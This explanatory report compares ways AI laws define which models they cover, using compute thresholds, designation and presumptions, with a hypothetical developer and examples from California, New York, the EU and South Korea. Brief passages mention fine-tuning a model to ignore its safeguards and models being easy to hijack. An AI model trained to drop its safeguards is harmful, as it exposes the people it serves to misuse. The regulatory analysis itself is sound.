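# Regulating AI models by class threshold or by individual designation

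## How a law decides which AI models it covers

Governments have begun to put special duties on the most powerful AI models, the large systems behind chatbots and autonomous software agents. Lawmakers have two basic ways to decide which models a law covers. They can set a general test, usually an amount of computation, and cover every model that meets it, or they can give an authority the power to name models one at a time. The European Union, California and the US federal government have each made a different choice, and many laws mix the two methods.

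A hypothetical company, Larkfield, trained a model called Heron on ten thousand chips over sixteen weeks, using about 3 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. In tests, Heron was unusually good at finding security holes in software.

A class rule sets a general test in advance and covers every model, or every firm, that meets it. Suppose a law covers every model whose training took more than 10^25 operations. Larkfield can add up the operations used to train its model Heron, see that the total is over the threshold, and know that the law applies without any official examining Heron. If lawmakers had set the threshold at 10^26, the law would not cover Heron, despite its security holes.

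Under individual designation, an authority decides that the law covers a particular named model or firm. Suppose the law sets no threshold and instead lets an agency name models that it judges dangerous. The agency tests Heron, finds a dangerous capability and issues a decision naming the model. Larkfield had no obligations under the law before that decision, and a rival's model with the same capability stays outside the law until the agency names it too.

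A law can also draw the line at 10^25 and let Larkfield object. Heron crosses the line, so it is covered, and it stays covered unless Larkfield gives the regulator convincing evidence that Heron, despite its size, does not pose the risk in question. Such a rule is called a rebuttable presumption because it treats any model that crosses the line as covered unless the provider shows otherwise. Larkfield would probably fail to convince the regulator, given what Heron can do.

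In practice, much depends on who has to prove something and what happens if nobody does. Under the class rule, Larkfield and the regulator can dispute only the calculation of whether Heron crosses the threshold, not whether it is dangerous. Designation requires the agency to gather evidence before Larkfield has any obligations, so Heron isn't covered if the agency is idle or underfunded. Under a presumption, Heron is covered unless Larkfield proves that it shouldn't be. The EU's AI Act uses a presumption for its heaviest tier of model duties, and the European Commission's *Article 52* leaves it to the provider to show that its model is an exception.

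### Scope and duties, models and companies

Lawmakers can decide a law's scope, including whether it covers Larkfield, separately from the duties it imposes. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, likewise distinguish what triggers a law from what it requires. They point out that the same trigger could lead to a few disclosure requirements or to the constant inspection that nuclear power plants face.

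California's *SB 53* (2025) attaches two sets of duties to one definition of a model. It defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Any company that deploys a new frontier model must publish a short transparency report. If the company and its affiliates had combined revenues above $500 million in the previous year, it must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Designation under the US government's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) has lighter consequences. It brings a model into a voluntary scheme, and the order rules out mandatory licensing.

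Disagreements about which models a law should cover are often about what the law would require of them. A threshold of 10^25 operations of training compute may be too low if crossing it means waiting months for a licence, but reasonable if it means filling in a form. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) relies on this distinction in arguing for compute thresholds. It proposes using them as a first filter, to decide which models regulators are told about and which models developers must test. What a company must then do about a danger should depend mostly on the test results.

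The duties always fall on a company. EU law calls this company the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. US laws usually call it the developer. But the trigger for those duties can be a fact about the model or a fact about the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan would drop the model as the trigger and cover any company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. Heron's operation count would then be irrelevant, and the law would cover all of Larkfield's frontier AI work.

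There are two good reasons to cover companies by their spending instead of covering individual models. First, models are hard to count. If Larkfield retrains Heron a little every week, it is not obvious when Heron becomes a new model that needs a new report. Second, some dangers do not come from any particular model, such as a spy stealing the recipe for training Heron or an employee sabotaging Larkfield's safety systems. But Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that dangerous capabilities may one day spread to firms well behind the frontier, which a spending test would miss. California combines the two approaches. A model, or even the start of training one, triggers its law, but some of the duties concern the company's wider conduct, such as how it guards unreleased models against theft.

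### Training compute and FLOP

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for very large and very small values. Training feeds a model enormous amounts of data and adjusts its internal numbers after each batch, so the number of operations grows quickly.

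FLOP measures an amount of compute and is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works. The article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* compares the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled, and a chip's FLOP per second to the car's speed. Ball and Ramakrishnan at one point mistakenly describe a Californian threshold as 10^26 operations per second. Heim and Koessler use the example of Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one A100 running for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Ten thousand of them running for sixteen weeks reach 3 × 10^25, which is where Heron's number comes from. Real chips run below their rated speed, so a company would need more chips or more time.

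Lawmakers like to use training compute because more of it has tended to produce more capable models, and because a developer can estimate it before training starts. But compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, as Bullock and colleagues (2024) note in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. Deciding which operations count towards the total is a further problem, with its own calculation rules.

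A class rule can use a measure other than compute, such as the number of users or a capability threshold, which is based on what a model can do in tests. Bullock and colleagues also describe a test based on ignorance, under which a model would count as "frontier" until regulators understood it. The test is modelled on US chemicals law, which treats any substance missing from an official list as new. With all of these measures, the closer a test gets to the actual danger, the harder it is to apply and the later the result arrives. Larkfield could know Heron's compute before training began, but it could measure Heron's ability to find security holes only after training.

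### Rules and standards

Long before anyone proposed to regulate AI models, legal scholars studied a more general version of this choice, between rules and standards. "Do not drive above 55 miles an hour" is a rule, and "do not drive dangerously fast" is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Louis Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act, while a court or an official settles the content of a standard afterwards, when applying it to what someone did.

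Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump later revoked, contained both a standard and a rule. The standard was part of its definition of the models it targeted, which referred to high performance at "tasks that pose a serious risk to security". Experts could reasonably disagree about whether Heron meets it. The rule applied the order's reporting duties to models above 10^26 operations until the Commerce Department wrote more detailed criteria. Heron, at 3 × 10^25, is clearly below that threshold.

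Kaplow argues that a rule takes more work to write than a standard, because somebody has to work out the right answer in advance, but less work for people to obey and officials to apply. Under a standard, more of that work is left to be done each time a case comes up. Suppose a rule takes F more days to write than a standard and saves s days on every case. The rule takes less work overall once the number of cases exceeds F divided by s. If the extra drafting takes 90 days and the rule saves 9 days per case, the two break even at ten cases, and the rule takes less work overall from the eleventh case on.

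So a rule is worthwhile when cases are many and alike. When there are few cases, it doesn't save enough work to justify drafting it. When cases vary, drafters must either add exceptions until F becomes enormous or accept a rule that fits badly, so judging case by case works better. Kaplow adds a second benefit of rules, separate from saving officials' time. People are more likely to do what the law requires if they can easily find out what that is. A vague standard may therefore change behaviour less, even if it contains the wiser policy.

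*Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, by the legal scholar Russell Korobkin (2000), keeps the cost comparison but drops the usual economic assumption that people respond to the law rationally. It also considers how people actually react to precise or vague rules.

Class rules and individual designation correspond only loosely to Kaplow's rules and standards. A court that applies a standard judges what someone has already done, whereas an agency that designates a model in March can put duties on its developer from March onwards. A class rule can also rest on a vague phrase. The EU's covers every model with "high-impact capabilities", which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. And an agency that designates every model above a fixed test score is applying a rule, one model at a time.

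The cost argument also applies to AI, though it does not clearly favor either approach. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten US companies are at the frontier, few enough for an agency to consider each one individually. But those companies constantly release and modify models, which increases the number of decisions. California's legislators worried about the cost of finding out whether the law applies. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider how early a developer can tell whether the law will apply, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it.

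### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

A threshold that officials can check easily will sometimes cover models that do not pose the risk (over-inclusion) and miss models that do (under-inclusion). Suppose Larkfield uses another 3 × 10^25 operations to train a model that writes pleasant prose in forty languages but is useless to a hacker. A class rule with a threshold of 10^25 operations covers it. Then Larkfield trains a small model, Wren, on Heron's answers, using only 2 × 10^24 operations. Wren finds security holes nearly as well as Heron does, but the rule does not cover it.

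Heim and Koessler note that a low compute threshold risks covering too many models and a high one too few, and that the amount of risk associated with a given amount of compute is not well understood. A fixed threshold can also become worse in both ways over time. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites estimates that algorithmic progress has the same effect as doubling the training compute budget every nine months. At that pace, a developer could match this year's 10^26-operation model with 10^25 operations in about two and a half years, and a 10^26 threshold would not cover the new model. As compute gets cheaper, more models that are far from the frontier will also cross the threshold.

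Drafters can guard against covering too few models or too many by how they join a second condition to a compute threshold. Bullock and colleagues give the example of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. An early version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations *or* expected to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size, which would have included small, efficient models. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced the performance test with a cost test. The final version covered only models that used more than 10^26 operations *and* cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have excluded cheaper models even if they passed the compute threshold.

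Kaplow's *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012) again separates how detailed a law is from when it gets its content, which is a reason not to blame these errors on rules as such. Crude rules fit badly because they lack detail. With more work, a detailed rule could fit as well as a careful official's judgment. Officials with the power to designate can also make both errors. They can name a harmless model because it is famous, or miss Wren because they have never heard of it.

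### Between the two pure forms

Four tests help compare the methods. Accuracy is how well a method avoids wrongly including or excluding models. Avoidance is how easily a company can arrange its affairs to stay outside the law. Speed is how soon the law reaches a new model. Fair procedure is whether a company can learn the reasons for a decision and contest them before someone independent.

Few laws rely only on a class threshold or only on individual designation. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act combines a general test of capability, a presumption that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP meet it, and a power to name individual models. Under US Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" by applying a threshold on a classified benchmark. This combines individual designation with something like a class threshold,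 one that the public cannot see.

A country can also end up using more than one method without planning to. The advocacy group ARI (2026) reported that three US states had enacted laws on frontier developers' safety frameworks by August 2026. That same month, it complained that the Trump administration was regularly blocking releases of new models on "unspecified criteria".

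## Thresholds that cover every model of a kind

Under a compute threshold, the developer does nearly all the work of applying the law. Suppose Larkfield plans Osprey, a bigger model than Heron. Before training starts, its engineers estimate how many operations the training will take, and its lawyers compare the estimate with the threshold in each law that might apply. If a law requires notice, Larkfield tells the authority. The engineers keep counting during training because a run can use more operations than planned. If Larkfield miscounts, people outside the company may not notice for some time.

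### Estimating the compute

Engineers can work out training compute from the model's design or from the machines that train it.

Larkfield's design gives Osprey 400 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and 15 trillion tokens of training text. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. For each token, a standard language model uses every parameter about once, in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how each parameter should change takes roughly four more. The total is about six operations per parameter per token:

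training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The formula counts a token each time the model processes it, so five trillion tokens read three times also make 15 trillion. It counts only the parameters the model uses for each token. Many large language models have a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. If Osprey used a quarter of its 400 billion parameters for each token, the formula would give only 9 × 10^24 FLOP. A model's total parameter count is therefore not enough to show whether it is above a threshold.

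The second estimate needs no knowledge of the design:

training compute ≈ chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × time

Suppose Larkfield uses 20,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 operations per second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100. They run for 52 days (roughly 4.5 million seconds) at an average of 40% of their rated speed. That also gives 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The 40% utilisation is the uncertain figure. At 30% the total would be 2.7 × 10^25, at 50% it would be 4.5 × 10^25, and even at an impossible 100% it would be 9 × 10^25.

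Larkfield can classify Osprey without an exact figure because all of these estimates are above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below the threshold of 10^26 in US state law. Larkfield would have to notify the European Commission, but California's frontier duties would not apply to Osprey.

When Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024, there was no standard method for this calculation. They did not think the details were critical, because the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 20% disagreement between two methods amounts to less than two months of growth. That matters little to a regulator who wants to catch roughly the right group of models, but it could determine whether a developer's model estimated at 9.5 × 10^25 operations crosses a 10^26 threshold.

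### The 2024 case for compute

Heim and Koessler argued, partly for practical reasons, that training compute was the best available measure for a first filter. A developer can calculate it cheaply and can estimate it before training, when there is no model to test. A cloud company can also confirm the total from how many chips a customer rented and for how long, without learning anything about the model's design. The check is weaker for a developer that owns its data centres.

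Legislators have made little use of compute providers as an outside check. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules, California's vetoed SB 1047 would have put duties on compute providers as well as developers. California's SB 53 and New York's law put duties only on developers.

The other part of the argument is that compute tracks capability. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls predictably as its training compute, data and parameters grow together, a pattern described by scaling laws. Models with less error tend to be more capable. Heim and Koessler therefore thought the measure hard to dodge, since a developer who cuts compute to stay below a threshold will usually end up with a weaker model. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms without a separate exemption.

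Training compute is more closely linked to a model's prediction error than to its particular skills. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of arithmetic in early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Scores on addition, subtraction and multiplication stayed near zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, then jumped. Some researchers reply that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and that the underlying skill improves smoothly. Either way, a regulator who knows a model's training compute can guess its general ability better than its ability to perform a particular dangerous task.

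Heim and Koessler accepted that other measures track risk more closely. One is effective compute, which adjusts the raw count for improvements in algorithms, so that a run with better algorithms scores higher than an equally large run with old ones. But nobody can measure that adjustment directly. They also wrote that regulators would need to add other measures if scaling laws stopped holding.

Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pre-training compute has aged badly. Pre-training is the long first run over huge amounts of text. Fine-tuning then adjusts the model with smaller, chosen sets of examples, and reinforcement learning has it attempt tasks and rewards the successful attempts. They reasoned that scaling laws describe pre-training compute, that fine-tuning usually adds around 1% to the total (14% in the largest case they knew of), and that nobody could keep re-measuring a model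 that many companies go on adjusting.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses pre-training compute as its example of a proxy that became unreliable. Reinforcement learning and test-time compute, the operations a model performs while answering, have since grown in importance. If a developer uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, a count of pre-training alone misses half of the training compute. Lawmakers in California and New York were right not to follow the 2024 advice on this point.

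### Where the 10^26 line came from

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for training AI models. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, it was the first compute threshold anywhere to take effect. A company planning to train a model above the threshold had to tell the federal government, report how it protected the model's weights (the trained parameters), and share the results of tests in which experts tried to make the model misbehave. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The order also set a separate reporting threshold for large computing clusters, measured in operations per second. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025.

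Days before that, the Commerce Department had published its AI diffusion rule, which dealt mostly with exports of AI chips. It also restricted exports of unpublished model weights if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

The number remained in use after both measures ended because state legislators had adopted it. SB 1047 used it and set a separate threshold for later training. Under that bill, a covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 operations became a new covered model, while one fine-tuned with less was only a "derivative" of the original.

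### California, New York and South Korea

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given by the law firm Goodwin in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The statute, archived in AGORA's collection of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), drops SB 1047's separate threshold for fine-tuning. Developers instead count the total computing power used in the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications", though the statute does not define "material".

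Because the threshold counts all the compute used to train a model, a model can cross it long after its first run. Suppose Larkfield pre-trains Osprey with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, then uses 5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is 8.6 × 10^25, still under the threshold of 10^26. If Larkfield trains the model with another 2 × 10^25 the next year, the total reaches 1.06 × 10^26 and Larkfield becomes a "frontier developer", though no single run used more than 5 × 10^25.

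If a small startup slightly fine-tunes another company's published model that was trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the result appears to be a frontier model because the combined compute is over the threshold. But the definition of a frontier developer requires that the company itself has used, or intends to use, enough compute to cross the threshold, so on a natural reading the law does not cover the startup.

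Because the law's definition includes the words "intends to use", a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it expects to pass 10^26 operations, even if the model is months from completion. The law covers only general-purpose models, so a model that only predicts the weather would fall outside it at any size.

The law also has a revenue test, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, notes that most of the requirements apply only to companies that cross both thresholds. A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million must still publish the short transparency report, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer above $500 million must also send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.

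New York first used a different test of size. Its RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, defined a large developer by its spending on compute. Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* gives the threshold as $100 million in total on training frontier models. The act also covered distilled models, which are small models that learn from a large model's output, if their compute cost more than $5 million. That clause was aimed at models like Larkfield's Wren, which learned from Heron's answers.

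When Hochul signed the act, she objected in a memorandum that it put broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed changes with the legislature, and she signed them on 27 March 2026. The amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. It also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and removed the clause on distilled models. The amending bill, available on the New York State Senate website, now defines a frontier model in almost the same words as California's law.

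The two laws still differ in what follows from crossing the threshold. New York allows 72 hours for reporting a safety incident. Its law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and it exempts accredited New York universities doing academic research. The larger difference is that New York requires companies to identify themselves. From 1 January 2027, when the amended act takes effect, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs.

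California has no such register. In New York, a company that wrongly believes it is below the threshold commits a violation by failing to register, separate from any failure to publish a required report. The state opened its registration portal in November 2026, as Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported. A week later the Attorney General announced a dedicated unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

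Illinois has followed with its own law, which takes effect in 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, puts safety duties on companies whose AI systems meet three conditions. The system's cumulative training compute must reach a level set by presidential decree, which is 10^26 FLOP. The system must also use the most advanced AI technology of the day and pose a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights. Companies with covered systems must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and run a process for handling accidents.

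The extra conditions make it harder for a developer to tell whether it is covered. An American developer knows it is once it passes 10^26 operations, but a Korean developer must also judge whether its technology is advanced enough and its system risky enough, and an official may disagree. Because the conditions can only shrink the class, they can exempt harmless large models but can't add dangerous small ones.

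| Law | In effect from | Compute line | Training after the first run | Revenue test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | More than 10^26 operations | Counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | More than $500 million in the previous year, for the heavier duties |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California |
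| South Korea, AI Basic Act and decree | 22 January 2026 | At least 10^26 FLOP, plus advanced technology and serious risk | Refers to "cumulative" training compute | None for the safety duties |

*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published by the Governor of California on 18 November, recommends mandatory standards, independent testing during training and deployment, and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. If enacted, the baseline standards would apply to all AI companies, which would make the 10^26 threshold less important for that part of the scheme. For any duty that still depended on the threshold, setting it in the wrong place would do more harm than it does now, when covered companies mainly have to publish documents.

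### Capability thresholds

To write a capability threshold, lawmakers have to pick a danger, choose a test for it, set a passing score and decide who runs the test. They might cover any model that can break into at least twenty of fifty practice computer networks. That rule would cover Wren despite its small size, but not Larkfield's model that writes pleasant prose in forty languages.

The precision of a capability threshold depends on the test. Suppose Osprey breaks into 17 networks by itself and 26 when Larkfield connects it to a program that lets it run commands and read the results. Either number could be its score. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as multiplying the training compute by 5 to 20. A model that falls below the threshold in March may cross it in June with better tools. A low score shows only that these testers,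 with their methods and budget, did not get more out of the model. A developer that tests its own model also has a reason not to try too hard.

Capability tests also come late, because they need a trained or at least half-trained model, and by then somebody could steal the model or the company could be using it internally. Heim and Koessler therefore wanted them only as a second step. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a page on the state's yearly review of its definitions, lists criteria that also favour compute over a hacking test, such as how early a company can tell whether the law covers it.

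SB 53 already uses capability thresholds as a second step. The state's threshold determines which large frontier developers must publish a framework, and each developer must define in its framework the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Two companies can therefore set different thresholds for the same danger. Brundage and colleagues observe that companies often set the level of unacceptable risk very high.

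They also note that a single test of general ability could miss a model trained on specialised data, which might score badly on broad benchmarks and still be dangerous in one field. They suggest setting one threshold for general ability and others for particular risks, and covering any model that meets at least one of them. Order 14110 similarly set a lower compute threshold for biological models. Adding thresholds also catches more harmless models, and to address this Brundage and colleagues discuss letting technically skilled regulators grant quick exemptions.

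### Lines that move with the frontier

A fixed numerical threshold becomes outdated as models improve. Lawmakers can avoid this by comparing models with each other. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best, judged on a broad set of benchmarks. They note that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has a similar definition, under which a frontier model outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months.

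Suppose the line for a frontier model is the best score from a year earlier on some agreed set of tests. If the best model scored 60 in December 2025 and the best in December 2026 scores 80, the line today is 60. Larkfield's model Osprey scores 70, so it is a frontier model. In December 2027 the line will rise to 80 without anyone amending a law, and Osprey will drop out unless Larkfield improves it. The one-year lag also lets Larkfield know next December's line in advance, although it cannot know before training how its own next model will score.

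One objection to a relative threshold is that models stay dangerous after they no longer meet it. When Osprey falls below the threshold in 2027, it will be as good at breaking into networks as it was the year before. A relative threshold suits a law meant to give officials an early look at new models, because nobody understands those models yet. But it is a poor fit for a law against a specific danger, unless defences improve as fast as the models do.

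The size of the class also depends on the pace of progress, as Brundage and colleagues concede. If scores stopped rising, last year's best score would equal this year's, and the class would include only the few models at the top. After a sudden leap, last year's best score would be far below the new state of the art, and many models would exceed it. They chose the relative definition for research and discussion because it keeps attention on what systems can do, but they acknowledge that legislators usually prefer thresholds based on compute, revenue or spending because these are easier to administer and more predictable for companies.

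The abandoned diffusion rule tied its threshold to the frontier in another way, by exempting closed models less powerful than the most powerful model whose weights anyone could download. The exemption would have grown as published models improved. The reasoning was specific to export control, where there is little point in stopping a company from sending a model abroad if foreigners can download a better one for free. The same exemption would work poorly for safety duties, because publishing a dangerous model would free less powerful closed models from them.

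### Covering companies instead of models

All these thresholds require someone to measure a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who propose covering companies by their spending on AI research, doubt that measuring models can keep working. In their view, the software built around a model and the computing power used to run it also matter. They also think laws aimed at a model's traits may quickly go out of date, and they expect regulators to have trouble updating the criteria.

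The case of Osprey supports them on the first point. Larkfield could make the model much better at hard problems by using ten times more compute on each answer, without adding to its training total. No US state law would take the change into account, but a rule that covered Larkfield as a company would apply either way.

Michigan's proposed House Bill 4668 also uses a company test. According to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the bill has no compute threshold and would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on any one model. The annual figure is a tenth of the $1 billion that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, so the bill would cover well more than the five to ten companies they have in mind. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, complains that such differences between states place conflicting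 demands on developers.

Spending is also hard to measure. A company's accounts do not list "frontier AI research" as a separate item, so Larkfield would have to decide how much of its chip bill to count as research when the same chips also serve customers. Revenue is much easier to find in the accounts, but a revenue test can miss companies that a safety law is meant to cover. Suppose Larkfield has raised $2 billion from investors, spends most of it on research, sells only $40 million worth of services a year, and trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Under SB 53, it would owe a short transparency report and incident reports, but not a safety framework. Under a $1 billion spending test, it would have the full set of duties.

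Both tests fail if capable models become cheap to develop. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this, and the California legislature wrote in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that new legislation may then be necessary. There was already some evidence of this problem in 2025. The Carnegie Endowment noted that the latest models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, were below California's compute threshold, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models. A spending test would cover DeepSeek only if it spent enough, and a state regulator would have little information about the spending of a foreign company that publishes no accounts.

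A company test can also cover too much. Larkfield's forty-language prose model would come under the law merely because the same company made Heron. This adds little work if the duties apply to the company as a whole, such as guarding its weights or protecting employees who report dangers. It adds much more if every model the company makes needs a separate report, and regulators would then have to decide again which models matter.

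Regulators can inspect a whole company without using a company-based threshold. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a developer's security, governance and internal use of AI as well as its models, since a model can do harm before anyone outside has access to it. They think their proposals would work much the same whichever threshold decides who gets an audit. Some duties in the state laws already concern the whole company. *Trust but Verify*, a guide to carrying out SB 53 by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), still lists which companies to cover among the choices that California has to get right at the start.

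## The EU's presumption of systemic risk and its power to name models

Under the American state laws, a developer whose general-purpose model passes 10^26 operations cannot get an exemption by arguing that the model is harmless, and a small, dangerous model is not covered until legislators amend the law. The EU's AI Act addresses both problems. A provider whose model crosses the EU's threshold can argue for an exception, and the European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

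Both remedies are in Articles 51 and 52. The 2026 "omnibus", a package of amendments that postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, among other things, did not change either article. In its published version of the amended Act, the European Commission labels the passages that the omnibus added or altered, and neither article has a label.

### Which models have systemic risk

The Act has two tiers of duties for general-purpose AI models. All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models "with systemic risk" must also test them (including by trying to make them misbehave), assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware against theft. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the basic paperwork, unless the model has systemic risk.

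A model first has to be general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) roughly treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can produce language, or make images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters on a lot of data takes about that much compute. A model that only plays chess or predicts the weather fails the test even at 10^24 FLOP. A model that only transcribes speech passes at that level because it produces text, but the Commission still considers it too narrow to be general-purpose.

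Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. EU law uses a similar presumption for "gatekeepers", the largest online platforms.

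The legal test is capability, and compute is only evidence of it. Read literally, Article 51 would cover Larkfield's small model Wren without any decision if Wren matched the best models, although its training took only 2 × 10^24 FLOP. But in its answers to common questions, the European Commission says it does not expect providers of models below 10^25 FLOP to notify it or follow the safety duties unless it has designated their model. In practice, then, a developer compares its training compute with a threshold, much as in California, and the Commission assesses capability.

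The 10^25 threshold can end up covering models that are no longer among the most advanced, because the guidelines treat "most advanced" as a level that rises as models improve, while the threshold stays fixed until the Commission amends it. Until then, providers whose models exceed the threshold but are well behind the best ones have to object to the presumption themselves.

### What counts towards 10^25

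The Act's threshold applies to cumulative compute. Under the guidelines, providers may estimate this total from either the model's design or the chips that trained it. As a general rule, they should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that updates the model's parameters. If a provider uses a model to write private training data, it must also count the compute used to write that data, including any text it discarded.

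Providers do not have to count compute for safety tests, for failed experiments whose only benefit was what researchers learned, or for auxiliary models such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning. They can also leave out the compute used to train a "parent" model from which a smaller model learns.

Wren's total depends heavily on whether its parent's training counts. Suppose Heron used 5 × 10^24 operations to write practice answers, and Larkfield kept the best tenth of them to train Wren. All 5 × 10^24 count, so Wren's total rises from 2 × 10^24 to 7 × 10^24, which is still under the threshold. If Larkfield also had to count the 3 × 10^25 operations that trained Heron, the total would be 3.7 × 10^25, well over the threshold. A company that trains on the output of somebody else's model may not know how much computation the parent's training took, so leaving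 it out keeps the total practical to calculate. But it also keeps small, capable models like Wren below the threshold, so only a designation can class them as posing systemic risk.

The guidelines allow compute estimates to be off by up to 30% in either direction. If Larkfield estimates 9 × 10^24 for another model, the true figure could be from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, so an honest estimate can fall below the threshold when the real total is above it. Larkfield would have to document its assumptions and track its compute during training and after release.

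Tracking continues after release because the guidelines treat everything a provider builds from one large pre-training run as a single model. If Larkfield retrains Heron a little every week, Heron remains one model with one running total, even if the new versions have different names. The Commission admits that there is not yet a good way to tell when a modification creates a new model, and it chose this broad definition to provide legal certainty.

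### Companies that modify someone else's model

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model only if it significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the original had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new model also has high-impact capabilities, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the heavier duties.

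Suppose a startup adapts Larkfield's model Osprey, which took 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train. The startup becomes a provider if the adaptation uses more than a third of that, or 1.2 × 10^25 operations. If Larkfield has never disclosed Osprey's compute and the startup cannot estimate it, the cutoff is instead a third of the legal threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24. Larkfield's secrecy would therefore make the startup more likely to be covered.

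The guidelines use a fraction because training a large model on a given amount of new data takes more compute than training a small one. A fixed number would have been harder on companies that adapt large models.

The Commission concedes that few modifications today reach a third of the original model's training compute, and calls the test forward-looking. Fine-tuning usually takes so little compute that a startup could make Osprey considerably more dangerous, for instance by training it to ignore its safeguards, with far fewer than 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Because the one-third threshold is only indicative, the Commission could still argue that the startup had significantly changed the model's systemic risk, but the startup would have had little warning.

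### Notifying the Commission and arguing back

Article 52 gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the requirement or after it learns that the model will. Under the guidelines, providers should estimate compute before the large pre-training run starts, so the deadline can pass before the model exists. Suppose Larkfield settles its plan for Osprey on 1 March and estimates 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. It must notify the Commission by 15 March, even if training runs from April to late May. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how Larkfield arrived at it.

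If extra training will take an existing model over the threshold, its provider has the same two-week deadline, starting the day it knows this will happen.

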